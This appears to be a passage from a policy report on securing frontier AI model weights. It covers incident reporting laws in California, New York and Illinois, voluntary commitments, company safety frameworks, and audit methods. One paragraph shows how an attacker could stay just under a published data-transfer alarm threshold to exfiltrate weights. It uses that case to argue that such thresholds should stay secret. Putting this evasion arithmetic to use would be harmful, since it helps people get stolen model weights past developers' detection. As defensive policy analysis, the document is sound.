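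None of these reports has to be public. California and New York exempt them from public records laws and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. If there are only one or two incidents a year, a summary will either reveal very little or make it easy to guess which company it describes.

### Voluntary commitments and federal rules

Voluntary commitments addressed insiders before most laws did. Seven companies, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made such commitments at the White House in July 2023, four months after LLaMA leaked. They agreed to restrict unreleased weights to staff whose jobs required access, run programmes to detect insider threats, and store weights securely enough to reduce the risk of an unsanctioned release.

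In May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights. They also agreed to disclose publicly how they carried out their commitments, except where doing so would increase risk, and to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Neither set of promises included a deadline for reporting a leak or a penalty for failing to prevent one.

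Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The internal controls could cover the security of weights, and the auditor might check it. But the accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty to report a leak.

Export law does not currently fill the gap either. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It did not cover weights already public. That May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. No general rule on weights appears to have replaced it. The government can still act against particular models, as it did in June 2026 when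 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. But even the rescinded rule was designed to control deliberate transfers abroad and would have done little to prevent an accidental release.

Companies listed on American stock exchanges, including Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, also have to follow a disclosure rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023. They generally must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. This is one of the few rules that could force a company to tell the public about a loss of weights before anyone was hurt. But an incident is material only if the information matters to investors, and a small model could be very dangerous without being worth much to such large companies.

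### What companies promise in their own frameworks

Company frameworks generally describe the danger as theft or exfiltration, which covers publication only if the person who posts the weights first has to take them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to connecting theft with publication. Its 2025 editions based their security recommendations on RAND's levels and cited the risk that people who obtain the weights could remove the model's safeguards. Meta's 2025 framework treated publication mainly as a decision for the company to make after assessing the risks. For its higher-risk models, Meta promised to limit access to a small group of experts and to protect against hacking and exfiltration as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

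Companies also differ in how directly they address insiders. In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft promised to protect high-risk models against insider threats as well as most cybercrime groups. Anthropic's framework also mentions insiders explicitly, but with the exclusions that led to the dispute described earlier. OpenAI relied on general security principles in its April 2025 framework, such as giving people only the access they need. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised to stop motivated non-state actors, a term that could include employees, from stealing critical information about its models.

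Promises to disclose incidents seem weaker. Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform governments if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed a serious risk that the company had not mitigated. Those conditions could be met without a leak. OpenAI said it would publish summaries of its security audits, but these might appear months after an incident. Both promises are less useful to defenders than the EU's five-day deadline, and companies can change their frameworks.

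These examples are from 2025, and companies revise such documents often. Since January 2026, California has required every large developer's framework to address transfers of weights by insiders as well as outsiders, and to explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The states chose not to require companies to disclose a leak that has hurt nobody, so a company that promises to do so is going beyond state law.

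### How much security detail to publish

When a developer publishes security details, people outside the company can check whether its promises are serious. The dispute over Anthropic's insiders was possible only because the company had published its definitions and recorded the change to them. Customers can also compare developers, and staff can cite a published rule when a manager wants to ignore it.

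But some details mainly help attackers. Suppose a developer disclosed that its alarm goes off when more than 50 gigabytes leave a storage system in one day. An attacker could send 49 gigabytes a day and move a two-terabyte model in 41 days without setting it off. With 16-fold compression, the transfer would take three days. Without the published threshold, the attacker would have to guess it, and guessing too high could expose the attempt.

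This argument is weaker for insiders, who account for more of the risk of unauthorised release than of the risk of theft. An engineer who works with the weights may already know the threshold or be able to find it in internal documents, so keeping it out of a public framework mainly protects against outsiders. Controls against insiders have to work even when the insiders know about them, as two-person approval usually does.

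It therefore makes sense for a company to publish which people and attackers its controls cover, whether anyone acting alone can copy or publish weights, which roles approve a release, and what it will disclose after a leak. These facts help an attacker little, and outsiders can use them to check whether the company keeps its commitments. The company should keep secret its alarm thresholds, the locations of copies, the names of approvers and any weaknesses it has not yet fixed.

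In California and New York, a developer can redact its published documents to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Under the EU Code, signatories publish only a summary of their Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They send the AI Office the whole report unless national security law requires redactions. Having the full report helps regulators judge a company's security, but it also gives hackers a reason to attack the regulators.

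Disclosing an incident is less risky than disclosing how the weights are protected, particularly after a public leak, when anyone can already download the files. After a secret theft, an immediate public statement might prompt the thief to destroy evidence or hide the copy better. Developers could avoid much of this problem by reporting confidentially within five days and publishing an account once it would no longer endanger the investigation. The EU Code requires the confidential report but not the public account.

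### What outside auditors can verify

From January 2028, large developers in Illinois will need an independent audit every year. A developer that first qualifies as large after that date gets 90 days, according to Wilson Sonsini. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report. The state's emergency agency and attorney general can request the full report. The EU Code is less demanding because it calls for external security reviews only when a signatory's own expertise is inadequate.

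The Illinois audit checks whether the developer complies with the law's framework requirements, so its value depends on how precise the framework is. An auditor can test a rule that two people must approve every export of weights, but can hardly test a promise to maintain appropriate security. The auditor can ask an engineer to export a dummy file without approval and see whether the system stops it. The auditor can also search a sample of machines for checkpoints missing from the company's registry, or compare the hashes of published models with those on the signed approvals. None of these tests requires the auditor to receive a copy of the weights.

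Auditors are much better at finding repeated breaches than single ones. Suppose a company recorded 10,000 requests to read weights in a year and staff ignored the two-person rule in 5% of them. An auditor who examined 60 requests at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. If the only breach was one engineer's unapproved export, the chance would be 0.6%. Software could check all 10,000 records, but it would miss a copy the engineer made without leaving a record.

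An auditor also can't prove that nobody has stolen the weights, since a skilled intruder may have deleted the evidence. But a good audit can show that an employee would need a colleague's help to publish the model, and that the company would probably notice the transfer.
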